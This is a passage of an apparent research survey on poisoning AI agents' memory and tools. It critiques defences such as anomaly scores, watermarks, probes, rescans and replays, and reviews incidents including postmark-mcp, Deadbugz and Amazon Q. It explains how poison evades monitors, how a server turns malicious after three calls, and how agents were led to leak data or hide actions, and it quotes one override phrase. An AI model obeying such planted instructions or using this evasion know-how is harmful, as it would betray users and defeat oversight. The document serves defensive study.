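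The researchers call this a structural blind spot, which slightly overstates their results. Compared with no defence, the model judge reduced corruption by 73% for single records, 57% for fragments and 75% for later contexts, so it did proportionally about as well on later contexts as on single records. A judge that understands the text can notice that a rule to copy outsiders into financial reports looks suspicious even before the end of the month. The consistency check fits the theory better, with reductions of 89%, 56% and 64% respectively.

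A larger memory also reduces the risk without any check, as in MemoryDojo. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of stored memories from 50 to 500 in two existing memory systems, corruption fell by 11 to 25 percentage points. The share of correct answers without poison fell by 1 to 8 points, because the search also missed more useful memories.

### Blocking everything also works

The last column of the table shows that, in tests without poison, most of the defences reduced correct answers by only about one percentage point. But those tests used only background memories, which the consistency and novelty filters accept without checking. The results are therefore very little evidence of how often these two filters would block a genuine new address or a real change of plan.

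As a separate control, Gao and colleagues tested a defence that rejects every new entry. It cut corruption to 3.70%, a better result than any defence in the table, but the agent correctly answered only 2.20% of tasks that required a legitimate update. An invoice agent with this defence would be very hard to poison, but it would also keep paying a supplier's old account after the supplier had switched to a new one.

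They didn't publish the same test for the other checks. For checks with an adjustable threshold, they aimed to keep 85% of clean memories, which implies losing about 15%.

### Does removing the poison restore the agent?

It mostly did in these tests. Gao and colleagues took the cases where the poison had reached the agent and repeated each task with only the poison removed.

| Level | Corrupted with poison | Corrupted after removal | Corrupted answers that became correct after deletion from the store |
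|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 37.39% | 1.06% | 96.4% |
| Fragments | 86.22% | 1.82% | 90.5% |
| Later context | 53.92% | 2.99% | 93.1% |

For the last column, the researchers deleted the poison from the whole memory and ran the search again, so other entries could take its place. The agent still recovered in more than 90% of cases. This is encouraging for cleaning up poisoned memories, but the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. The first two columns also suggest that fragments are a serious threat once they are together, though they are the hardest kind of poison to build and retrieve.

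### A check that takes about a millisecond

Poison usually has to resemble users' questions, or the memory search won't retrieve it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, treats an unusually strong resemblance as a warning sign. An embedding $E$ turns a text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. For a new entry $c$ and a history $H$ of recent questions, the score is

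$$s(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q\in H}\cos(E(c),E(q))+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{q\in H}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(E(c),E(q)).$$

The first half catches an entry aimed at one question, and the second catches an entry that is fairly similar to many questions. The check rejects an entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for 50 harmless entries.

The check is attractive because an attacker who gradually moves an entry's vector away from a question, to lower the maximum similarity, also makes the entry less likely to appear in a search for that question. But attackers change words rather than vectors, and words change in discrete steps, so the vector does not move gradually. Gowda found that rewording let 80–100% of poisoned entries pass, and the search still retrieved them just as often. An extended version of the check that also examines letter patterns caught some of these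 entries but not all.

Gowda compared several checks on three attacks: AgentPoison, which uses a trigger phrase, MINJA and InjecMEM.

| Check | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | Clean entries rejected | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.2 ms |
| Pattern rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% | 0.1 ms |
| Similarity to 16 fixed questions | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% | 0.5 ms |
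| Anomaly score | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 ms |
| First three checks combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.1 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge (separate test) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | about 1,200 ms |

The anomaly score is more than 1,000 times faster than the model judge. It caught every AgentPoison entry once its history of questions included the attacker's trigger phrase, but a defender may not have seen that phrase before the attack. These percentages are rough because the test used only 5 to 15 poisoned entries per attack, and the detection rate for MINJA ranged from 40% to 100% across the paper's tests.

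The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the software adds to every legitimate entry so that it can reject entries without the pattern. It works against someone who writes directly to the database. But in most of the attacks described earlier, the agent itself saves the poison, and the software could watermark that entry like any other. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails when automatic storage bypasses the control. The combined check gives the watermark half of the weight, so its perfect result is unlikely to carry over to such attacks.

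The judge's perfect score is also weak evidence. The poisoned entries contained obvious commands such as "override all safety checks", and the collection of 1,000 clean memories was mostly or entirely artificial. The test used only 20 poisoned and 50 clean entries for each attack, so even with no false alarms in those 50, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. In MemPoison, where the judge was a smaller model and the poison was less obvious, 17.84% of answers were still corrupted.

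The difference in speed matters mainly for large jobs. An agent that saves a few notes at the end of a session can wait 1.2 seconds for the judge to check each one. Checking a million documents for a new retrieval store would take about 13 minutes with the anomaly score, but nearly 14 days with the judge if it read them one at a time.

Partial detection may not slow an attack much when agents share a memory. Gowda simulated 20 such agents, starting with five poisoned entries. At the usual threshold, four of the five passed the anomaly check, and the poison reached 90% of the agents as quickly as with no defence. A stricter threshold of one standard deviation stopped the spread, but if the scores of clean entries follow a bell curve, it would also reject about 16% of clean entries instead of about 2%.

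### When the assistant decides what to remember

In assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model that reads a document can also save a memory, so its own judgement is a kind of check before storage. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested how well this check works against what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes the assistant save a false memory about the user that stays inactive until a relevant conversation.

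The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these memories, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were about actions for an agent to take. The attack used a reusable template, which the researchers refined by having one language model propose versions and another criticise those that failed. They reconstructed each company's instructions and document format, partly from leaked prompts, to imitate the real products.

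| Model | Saved: preferences and beliefs | Saved: agent actions | Used later: preferences and beliefs | Used later: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

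The "used later" columns cover new sessions on a related subject in which the assistant retrieved the false memory. The assistant retrieved it in 90–98% of all related sessions, and in 3–18% of sessions where the task was unrelated to the memory.

The researchers planted memories directly for these later tests instead of using only those each model had saved. Claude's 60% for agent actions was therefore measured with memories it would rarely have saved. The whole attack, from document to harmful action, worked in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. That calculation used a separate model to choose which memories to retrieve.

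Pulipaka and colleagues also had a separate model decide what to save. It saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so poison could reach it only through the reply. This lowered the rate for all six assistants. For GPT-5.4's preferences and beliefs, for example, it fell from 99.4% to 80.4%. Across a smaller set of documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the poison 24.3% of the time in this role, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 63.8%.

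The attack also worked on the companies' live websites, succeeding in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attempts used only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results don't measure how often the attack would succeed in general. In the full test, it succeeded far less often against Claude.

### Warnings in the prompt

An easy defence is to tell the assistant to ignore requests in documents to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simple instruction, an instruction that a program had repeatedly improved, and tags marking the document as untrusted. Each cell gives the share of false preferences and beliefs that the assistant saved, first under the original attack and then under one adapted to the defence.

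| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Improved instruction | Untrusted tags | Simple instruction and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
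| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

How well an instruction works depends on the model. The simple instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.4. The improved instruction worked very well for Kimi until the researchers adapted the attack. With the best defence for each model, no more than 3% of adapted attacks succeeded on five of the six models, and about 25% succeeded on DeepSeek. With either instruction, models still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

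### Scanning the document first

Another option is to scan the document before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues used language models to find the planted text so that the software could remove it. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the text. Removing only the attack is better than rejecting the whole document, because the user can still get an answer about the rest.

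They also used probes to look for signs of an attack inside the models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while reading. The probes separated poisoned from clean documents with an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned document scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

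A probe trained on one model did no better than guessing on another, scoring 0.48–0.54. Aligning the two models' activations raised the score to 0.74–0.85. A company that rents its model can't use probes or MindGuard.

A check with an AUROC of 0.95 may still miss many poisoned documents. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean documents catches only about half of the poisoned ones. With an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that flags the same share of clean documents catches about five in six poisoned ones.

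### False alarms at 10,000 writes a day

As with tool scanners, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's agents save 10,000 entries a day, of which 10 are poisoned. A check catches 80% of the poison, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each alarm. These four numbers are assumptions. If $p$ is the share of entries that are poisoned, $d$ the share of poison caught and $f$ the share of clean entries flagged, then

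$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

The check catches eight poisoned entries a day in every row below.

| Clean entries flagged | Basis for the rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Upper limit in the anomaly score's main test | 40 | 1 in 6 | 24 minutes |
| 1% | Measured for the 16 fixed questions | 100 | 1 in 13 | 54 minutes |
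| 9% | Anomaly score, threshold set with questions on matching subjects | 899 | 1 in 113 | 7.6 hours |
| 15% | Implied by the 85% target in MemPoison | 1,499 | 1 in 188 | 12.6 hours |
| 95% | Anomaly score, threshold set with random questions | 9,491 | 1 in 1,187 | 79 hours |

Three of the five false-alarm rates belong to the same check. Gowda measured no false alarms in the main test. In another test, the rate was 9–14% when the threshold was set with questions on matching subjects and more than 95% when it was set with random questions. A company that set the threshold with the wrong questions could have the check reject nearly all clean data.

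Poisoned entries may also be much rarer than 10 a day. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on web pages at a rate of about eight in a million. At that rate, one poisoned entry would arrive about every 12 days, and a check that flags 1% of clean entries would raise more than 1,200 false alarms in that time.

A second check can reduce the number of alarms people must review. Gowda suggests using a fast score for every entry and a model judge for doubtful ones. In the 15% row, the judge would take about half an hour to process all the alarms. If we also assume that it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, people would have about 83 alarms to review, of which seven or eight would be real. The two poisoned entries that the first check missed would never reach the judge.

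If the company skipped the review and let the check delete whatever it flagged, the agents would lose about 1,500 genuine notes a day at the 15% rate, including changes of address and bank account.

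## How can poison be found after it has been stored?

A poisoned note that passes the write-time check can still be found later. The agent saved the false supplier note on day 0, first retrieved it on day 6 and first acted on it on day 14. The table shows when each later check could first have caught it.

| Way of finding it | First chance in the invoice case | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescan of the store | The next scheduled scan after day 0 | The full text of every note, with its date and source |
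| Inspection at retrieval | Day 6 | The user's request and the exact text that the memory supplied |
| Comparison with and without the note | Day 14 | A snapshot of the agent, its context and its tools just before it acts |
| Monitoring of tool calls | Day 14 | The name, time and parameters of each call, and every memory lookup |
| Report from a person | Day 31 | A link from the payment back to the note behind it |

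### Scanning the store again

No one has to wait for a rescan, so it can use a slow, thorough scanner. The model judge in Gowda's tests took 1.2 seconds per note, so a nightly scan of 20,000 notes would take less than seven hours.

Suppose a scan runs every $S$ hours and has the same probability $p$ of recognising the poison each time, whatever happened on earlier scans. If the poison is equally likely to arrive at any moment between two scans, it waits $S/2$ hours on average for the first. Finding it takes $1/p$ scans on average, so there are another $1/p-1$ intervals of $S$ hours after that. The mean delay is

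$$\frac{S}{2}+S\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=S\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A daily scan that catches the poison half the time would take an average of 24 × (2 − 0.5) = 36 hours to find it. Scanning every 12 hours would cut that to 18 hours.

The real delay is usually much longer, because a scanner that misses poison once tends to miss it again. Even a language model, whose classifications can vary a little between runs, mostly repeats its mistakes.

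The next table compares three imaginary scanners that run once a day. Each catches half of the poisoned notes on its first scan.

| Scanner | Still undetected after 7 scans | Still undetected after 30 scans | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every note with probability 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost none | 36 hours |
| Catches half the notes with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1 | 24% | 2% | 121 hours |
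| Always catches half the notes and never catches the rest | 50% | 50% | Unlimited |

When $p$ differs between notes, the formula should use the average of $1/p$. A few notes that the scanner rarely recognises can account for most of that average, and if there are some it can never recognise, the mean delay is infinite.

A company with the third scanner might not realise this. It would find half of the poisoned notes, after 12 hours on average, and have no record of the rest. Its reported delay would be a third of the 36 hours in the first row, even though half of the poisoned notes would stay in the store for good. Testing the scanner once wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all three scanners catch 50% on the first scan. The company would have to plant test notes, scan them several times and check whether later scans find any that the first one missed.

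A scanner whose verdicts vary randomly also keeps raising new false alarms. If it wrongly flags a random 1% of clean notes each night, it will have flagged about 26% of them at least once after 30 nights. A scanner that always gives the same verdict on the same note repeats the same false alarms, so a reviewer can dismiss each one permanently.

Rescanning is most useful when something has changed since the last scan. The company may have improved the scanner or learned that an address belongs to an attacker. The rest of an attack split across several notes may also have arrived, as with the fragments that Gao and colleagues tested. A scanner that rereads each note by itself will keep passing these fragments, so it would have to read related notes together.

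### Inspecting notes as the agent retrieves them

Retrieval already brings related notes together, and a check at this point can also take the user's request into account. A new account number is more suspicious when the user has asked to pay someone than it was when it arrived. The check also runs only on notes that the agent is about to use.

Finding stored poison depends heavily on the quality of the checker. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested six defences in 5,040 runs with nine open-weight models. In the attack, a document that looks like a compliance memo says that all outgoing emails must also go to an outside "audit monitor". The agent saves this rule in one session, does harmless work in two more, and is then asked for a project status email.

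Two of the defences, a classifier built from 60 examples and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, checked documents as the agent retrieved them. Both checked the malicious memo, but neither flagged it as an attack, and a model with 7 billion parameters also missed it in a follow-up test. Three frontier models flagged the same text when Leong asked them to classify it. These checks were on documents from a retrieval store rather than notes from memory, but a small checker would probably also miss a copy of the rule saved in memory.

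The 1.5-billion-parameter judge also let a document through whenever it timed out or gave an unreadable answer. A company that uses such a judge should log these failures separately, because otherwise the affected documents look the same as ones that passed the check.

Using a frontier model for every retrieval adds cost and delay. If the memory supplies five notes and the judge takes 1.2 seconds for each, checking them one at a time makes the analyst wait an extra six seconds. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) proposes a cascade of three tiers for this problem. It starts with a structural detector that doesn't call a language model. It also includes a language model judge whose threshold is set by conformal calibration, which uses scores on known examples to keep a chosen type of error below a set rate. The guarantee holds only if future notes resemble those examples, and an attacker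 has good reason to write notes that don't.

This check needs a log of everything that entered the agent's context, because a log of search results alone would omit linked records like the poisoned one that Memora added.

### Comparing what the agent does with and without a note

The checks so far look for suspicious text. Another approach is to take a note away and see whether the agent does something different.

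*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to change each memory and check the effect, using the example of an agent that books flights. The agent retrieves five memories before searching for a flight and paying. One looks suspicious because it is oddly worded and closely matches the request, but it is harmless. Another looks routine but gives the attacker's address as the place to send payment details. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Changing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak, but changing any of the other four doesn't.

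To measure the effect of one memory, the researchers restore the agent to its state just before an action. A language model rewrites the memory to remove any harmful instruction or association but keeps the harmless facts. The agent continues to the end of the task, and the researchers compare the result with a run that uses the original memory. Everything else stays the same, including the tools' state and the random seed.

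Each rewritten version tests a single memory, so $K$ memories need $K$ replays. Rewriting them all at once would take only one replay, but it wouldn't show which memory was responsible. Longer tasks also need more computation, because each replay has to run every remaining step. In a ten-step task, a replay from the first step runs ten steps, one from the second runs nine, and so on, which adds up to 55 steps. With five memories at each step, a full analysis takes 50 replays and 275 steps, before any repeats to allow for randomness. This would be too slow to do before every payment.

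DriftGuard does the replays in advance and uses them to train a faster model. For each memory, the replays answer four yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did the attack disappear?
- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did the agent now complete the task?

The researchers repeat each comparison and take the majority answer to each question. They then train a risk model to predict the four answers from the information available before the agent acts. Once trained, the model scores each retrieved memory in a single pass, with no replays. If any of the four predicted risks reaches a set threshold, the software neutralises that memory before the agent continues.

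Pan and colleagues report that the risk model identifies harmful memories accurately across several agents and attack benchmarks, and takes about as much computing to run as a lightweight safety filter. That would be a big improvement on 50 replays. But the risk model predicts a memory's effect without measuring it, so it could be wrong about an attack unlike those in its training data. The training data may also lean towards easier cases. The researchers discard a comparison if the rewriting didn't remove the harmful part, so poison that the rewriting model can't detect probably never becomes a training example.

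Testing one memory at a time can also miss poison that has been copied. Suppose the agent retrieves both the original supplier note and the later summary with the same false account number. If the software removes only one of them, the agent still finds the number in the other and prepares the same payment, so neither appears to matter even though together they cause the wrong payment. Later copies often turned up alongside the original in MemoryDojo, so this could be fairly common. Grouping notes that make the same claim and removing each group together would avoid this problem.

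Replays also need far more detailed records than the other methods. The company has to save the agent's context, the retrieved notes, the model version and the state of every tool. The replay must use simulated tools, or the agent will pay the supplier again.

### What a log of tool calls can show

Many companies already log their agents' tool calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines whether those logs are enough to detect stored poison. It first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision reversed its main practical conclusion.

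Its attack is like the one with the compliance memo. The agent saves a malicious rule, looks it up in a later session and sends information to the attacker. The detector uses only the names, order and times of the tool calls, and it checks for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message.

Whether this pattern appears depends on how the agent gets its memories, a property that Leong calls retrieval observability. In some systems, the model has to call a tool to look up a memory, and the log records the call. In others, the surrounding software adds memories to the context automatically, so the log of the agent's tool calls contains no record of the retrieval.

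When the attacker's address was available only through a memory tool, all 289 successful attacks showed the pattern, across four models and two ways of sending data out (email and document sharing). This is nearly true by definition, because the agent has to look up an address before it can use it. The attacks also used only 87 different scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 289 independent cases would be. No single test in the study was large enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

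When the software supplied the memory automatically, the pattern generally disappeared. In one comparison, where both versions used GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in the log in 39 of 39 successful attacks with a memory tool and in 0 of 57 with automatic retrieval. For a version of MINJA, the figures were 80 of 80 and 0 of 141. In another experiment, the pattern still appeared in about a quarter to a third of successful attacks with automatic delivery, but the memory store contained only decoys and not the attacker's rule, so those lookups would have led an investigator to the wrong notes.

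The difference would matter for the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, because OpenClaw's memory searches could be logged, but Hermes loads its memory without a lookup to log.

#### Why the detector failed

The pattern also appears in harmless sessions. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and then emails her makes the same sequence of calls as one that is leaking data. In a test with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions raised an alarm, including every one in which the agent looked something up and then sent an email.

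If 1% of sessions were under attack, at most 3.85% of the detector's alarms, or about one in 26, would be real. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise roughly 2,400 to 5,700 false alarms to find 100 attacks. The detector would be even less suitable for an invoice agent, which presumably has to look up a supplier's details before almost every payment.

A classifier trained on these logs separated attacks that worked from attacks that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. All 2,520 of its training sessions contained poison, so this score does not show whether it can tell poisoned sessions from clean ones. Its features took only 22 distinct combinations of values, and a lookup table of those combinations did equally well.

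Leong also tested checks on the recipient. An alarm for any outside address flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and an alarm that required both an outside address and the suspicious sequence still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the study recommended using the sequence as a first filter and then checking the recipient, but the revision withdraws that advice.

This is a fairly convincing case against a detector that uses only the order of calls, but logs may still be useful. A monitor that could also read the parameters and the source of each note could check whether the account number in a payment came from an unverified email. It would not flag most ordinary payments, although it would still flag genuine changes of bank account. None of these studies measured how well this works.

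A company can record what the software automatically adds to the context, along with the tool calls. Leong points out that standard formats for monitoring data already have separate entries for retrieval and memory operations. For Hermes, the company would need to record which notes were in the system prompt at the start of each session.

### Agents that look normal

Monitoring an agent's behaviour can reveal poison only after the poison has changed that behaviour. Leong's experiments with the compliance memo show that an agent can seem safe when its task gives it little opportunity to leak information. When the user asked for a draft of an email, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they hardly sent any emails at all because the user had asked only for a draft. When the user instead supplied the content and asked the agent to send it,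 GPT-5.4 leaked the information in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku in 6.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina followed 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory over a series of interactions. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers or slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the colleague writes that some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour through much of an interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes these attacks as looking harmless for almost the whole task and taking effect only in the last few interactions. It says the study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*.

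Neither account gives a number of interactions or the share of attacks that stayed hidden, so it is hard to know what "late" means for a real agent. The simulated interactions also don't correspond to a fixed number of days.

The study also found that an agent's behaviour could become more worrying, then less worrying, before the attack fully developed. A team that closes an alarm because the agent seems to have returned to normal could therefore miss the attack. The researchers sensibly recommend testing a whole sequence of interactions, but Leong's results suggest that the sequence also has to include the right request. After an agent has read a suspicious document, checking what it saved may be quicker than waiting for it to misbehave.

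### Reports from users and outside researchers

A person can notice poison that every automatic check has missed, usually because it has caused visible harm. The paper supplier phoned because it hadn't been paid. If the poison had made the agent recommend a slightly worse supplier, there might have been no call.

Outside researchers can usually see attempts to plant memories, but not users' saved memories. For example, Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) shows which companies were trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" links, but not which users' assistants saved the planted recommendations. To find those users, each assistant's provider would have to search its users' saved memories for the recommendations, including reworded versions.

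Someone who receives a report needs to trace the harmful action back to the note that caused it. If the log records which notes were in the agent's context when it made the day-14 payment, the clerk only has to check those. Otherwise, the clerk can search the store for the account number, but this will miss a note that only says to use the details in the supplier's latest email.

Replays are also much more practical at this stage, because nobody is waiting for the agent to answer. *MemAudit* (Pan et al., 2026) proposes an audit to run after someone has observed harmful behaviour. The audit combines a score for how much each memory influenced the agent with a graph of how consistent the memories are with one another. An investigator with one bad payment to explain and five suspect notes can test each note separately with only five replays, though the payment has already gone through.

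## How long did real cases go unnoticed?

No public case yet matches the invoice example, in which a false note stayed in an agent's private memory until a supplier phoned. The real cases with usable dates involve tools, a coding extension, software packages and skills (instructions that users install to teach an agent a new job). Anyone could download and inspect all of these.

The table covers cases in which someone altered or tried to alter an agent's instructions or tools. It leaves out laboratory demonstrations such as MemoryTrap. It also leaves out the "Summarize with AI" links, because Microsoft's 60-day figure is how long it searched, not how long the links went unnoticed. An empty cell means the date is unknown.

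| Case | Entry | First known harm | Detection | Public warning | Removal from the source | Removal from victims' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension | 13 July 2025 (code), 17 July (release) | | By 18 July | 23 July | 18 July (code) | |
| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | | 17–25 September | 25 September | By 25 September | |
| First wave of ClawHub skills | | | 27 January–1 February 2026 | By 4 February | | |
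| OmniCogg skill on ClawHub | | | By March 2026 | March | After mid-May | |
| TradingView skills on ClawHub | 17 May 2026 | | By the end of May | June or later | | |
| TrapDoor packages | 19 or 22 May 2026 | | By 24 May | 24 May | | |
| Deadbugz | 10 August 2026 (attempted) | | By 11 August | By 11 August | | |

Two columns are empty because nobody has published when any of these attacks first harmed a user or when the last affected user removed the poison. The "detection" column shows when someone found the poisoned item at its source. A company's dwell time would instead run from the day it installed the item to the day it discovered the poisoning, and no company's figure is public.

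### postmark-mcp

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. A developer with no connection to Postmark published it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. From version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, the server blind-copied outgoing emails to an address on the developer's domain.

The security company Koi reported the backdoor eight days later, on 25 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database that security scanners can search automatically, followed at 04:14 UTC on 26 September.

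The backdoor can therefore have gone unnoticed by everyone for at most eight days. Koi says its software detected the change as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it, which would put detection on 17 September. But Koi doesn't give a date for the alert, or say when its researchers read the code and contacted the developer. If the alert did come on the first day, most of the eight days passed between the alert and the warning, and a faster detector wouldn't have shortened that delay.

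#### Two days of clean versions, not months

The npm package postmark-mcp had been available for about two days when it turned malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports that the first version appeared on 15 September and that the developer had reached version 1.0.18 by 17 September. Koi describes fifteen versions that worked flawlessly and developers who recommended the package to their teams, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

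Postmark also says that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", but two days is hardly long enough for that. The name probably did more to win users over, because it matched Postmark's genuine project on GitHub, which Postmark had not yet published on npm.

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News, a security news site, reports 1,643 in total. Both figures can be roughly right, because the package was on npm for only about ten days and nearly all of its downloads could have fallen within one week. Koi's wording suggests a steady 1,500 downloads every week, but the package was not available long enough for that.

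Koi assumes that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gives about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It calls this a guess. Some people will have downloaded a clean version, one organisation can account for several downloads, and automated systems that copy or scan npm add to the count. Nobody has named an affected organisation.

#### A scan of descriptions would have found nothing

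Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18. The email-sending tool takes ordinary details from the model, such as the recipient, subject and text. The server's code then adds the hidden recipient and returns a message that lists only the visible one. The agent never sees the added line, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes it as telling agents to make the copy.

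Scanning the tool's description or pinning its hash would therefore not have raised an alarm. Snyk calls the attack a code backdoor, not context poisoning, but still recommends its tool-poisoning scanner as a precaution. Comparing the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 reveals the change immediately. The victim's records of sent mail, which Postmark told users to check, might also reveal it.

The published code also shows that the backdoor was less thorough than most accounts suggest. In version 1.0.18, the server's second tool, which sends emails based on a template, doesn't add the hidden recipient.

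After Koi contacted him, the developer deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running. Koi says that MCP servers don't appear in companies' software inventories, so a company might not know it had anything to uninstall. If so, it could still be exposed more than a year later.

### Deadbugz

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security found. On 10 August 2026, between 21:52 and 23:07 UTC, one account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) to unrelated AI and developer projects on GitHub. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to a configuration file, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own computer, and two were for directories or listings.

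The server offers one tool to format text and another to summarise it. It counts each client's tool calls and behaves normally for the first three. After that, its tool descriptions contain instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user.

A scanner that connects, reads the tool list and disconnects would find only harmless text. A tester would have to make three calls and then request the list again to expose the attack. Pinning the tool metadata would reveal the changed descriptions, but the server also puts malicious text in the ready-made prompts it offers. A client would have to pin those too.

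Fogel's disclosure was online by 21:24 UTC on 11 August, less than 24 hours after the first pull request. That was fast, but the attacker had made the campaign easy to spot, because one account had sent 23 similar changes in about 75 minutes and the server's source code was public.

When Fogel checked, 19 of the pull requests were closed and four were still open. No maintainer had merged any of them through GitHub, though someone could have copied a change by hand. Fogel names no victim and doesn't say when the server was taken down. The campaign's files contain an older address for the server, so it may have been reachable before 10 August. The 24 hours is how long Pillar took to find the pull requests, and there may have been no poisoned agent.

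### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding assistant, available as an extension for the editor VS Code. In July 2025 an intruder changed the extension so that it would start the agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and let it use every tool without asking permission. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to date most of the steps.

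| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The intruder adds the malicious prompt to the code repository | 0 |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The intruder changes the packaging script so that releases will include it | 20 minutes |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 | 4 days |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon reverses the change to the packaging script | 5 days 3 hours |
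| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases the corrected version 1.85.0 | 5 days 8 hours |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media publishes the story | 9 days 18 hours |
| 24 July, 01:00 | Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes a security bulletin | 10 days 5 hours |

The altered script fetched the prompt only when Amazon built a production release, so the test builds looked clean.

Academic researchers in China reported that an outsider could steal a code repository's access token through CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software. While investigating their report, AWS (2025) found that an attacker had already used this method. AWS gives no date for the discovery, but it must have come before the reversal on 18 July, which had three reviewers, an unusual number for that project. The malicious code therefore went unnoticed for at most about five days in the repository and 27 hours in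 the released extension.

Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the discovery to 23 July and the corrected version to 24 July, but GitHub records show that the corrected version came out on 19 July. The public learned about the attack on 23 July, more than four days after the fix. Until then, anyone still using version 1.84.0 had no particular reason to update.

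According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. Wiz writes in *CodeBreach* that the code executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both accounts could be true if the extension ran the added code and the command inside it then failed. Neither company reports any damage, but the attacker's mistake prevented it, since the code was detected only after the release.

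AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and asked users to update because existing installations still contained the code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, but that is the extension's total since launch. The number of people who received version 1.84.0 is unknown.

### TrapDoor

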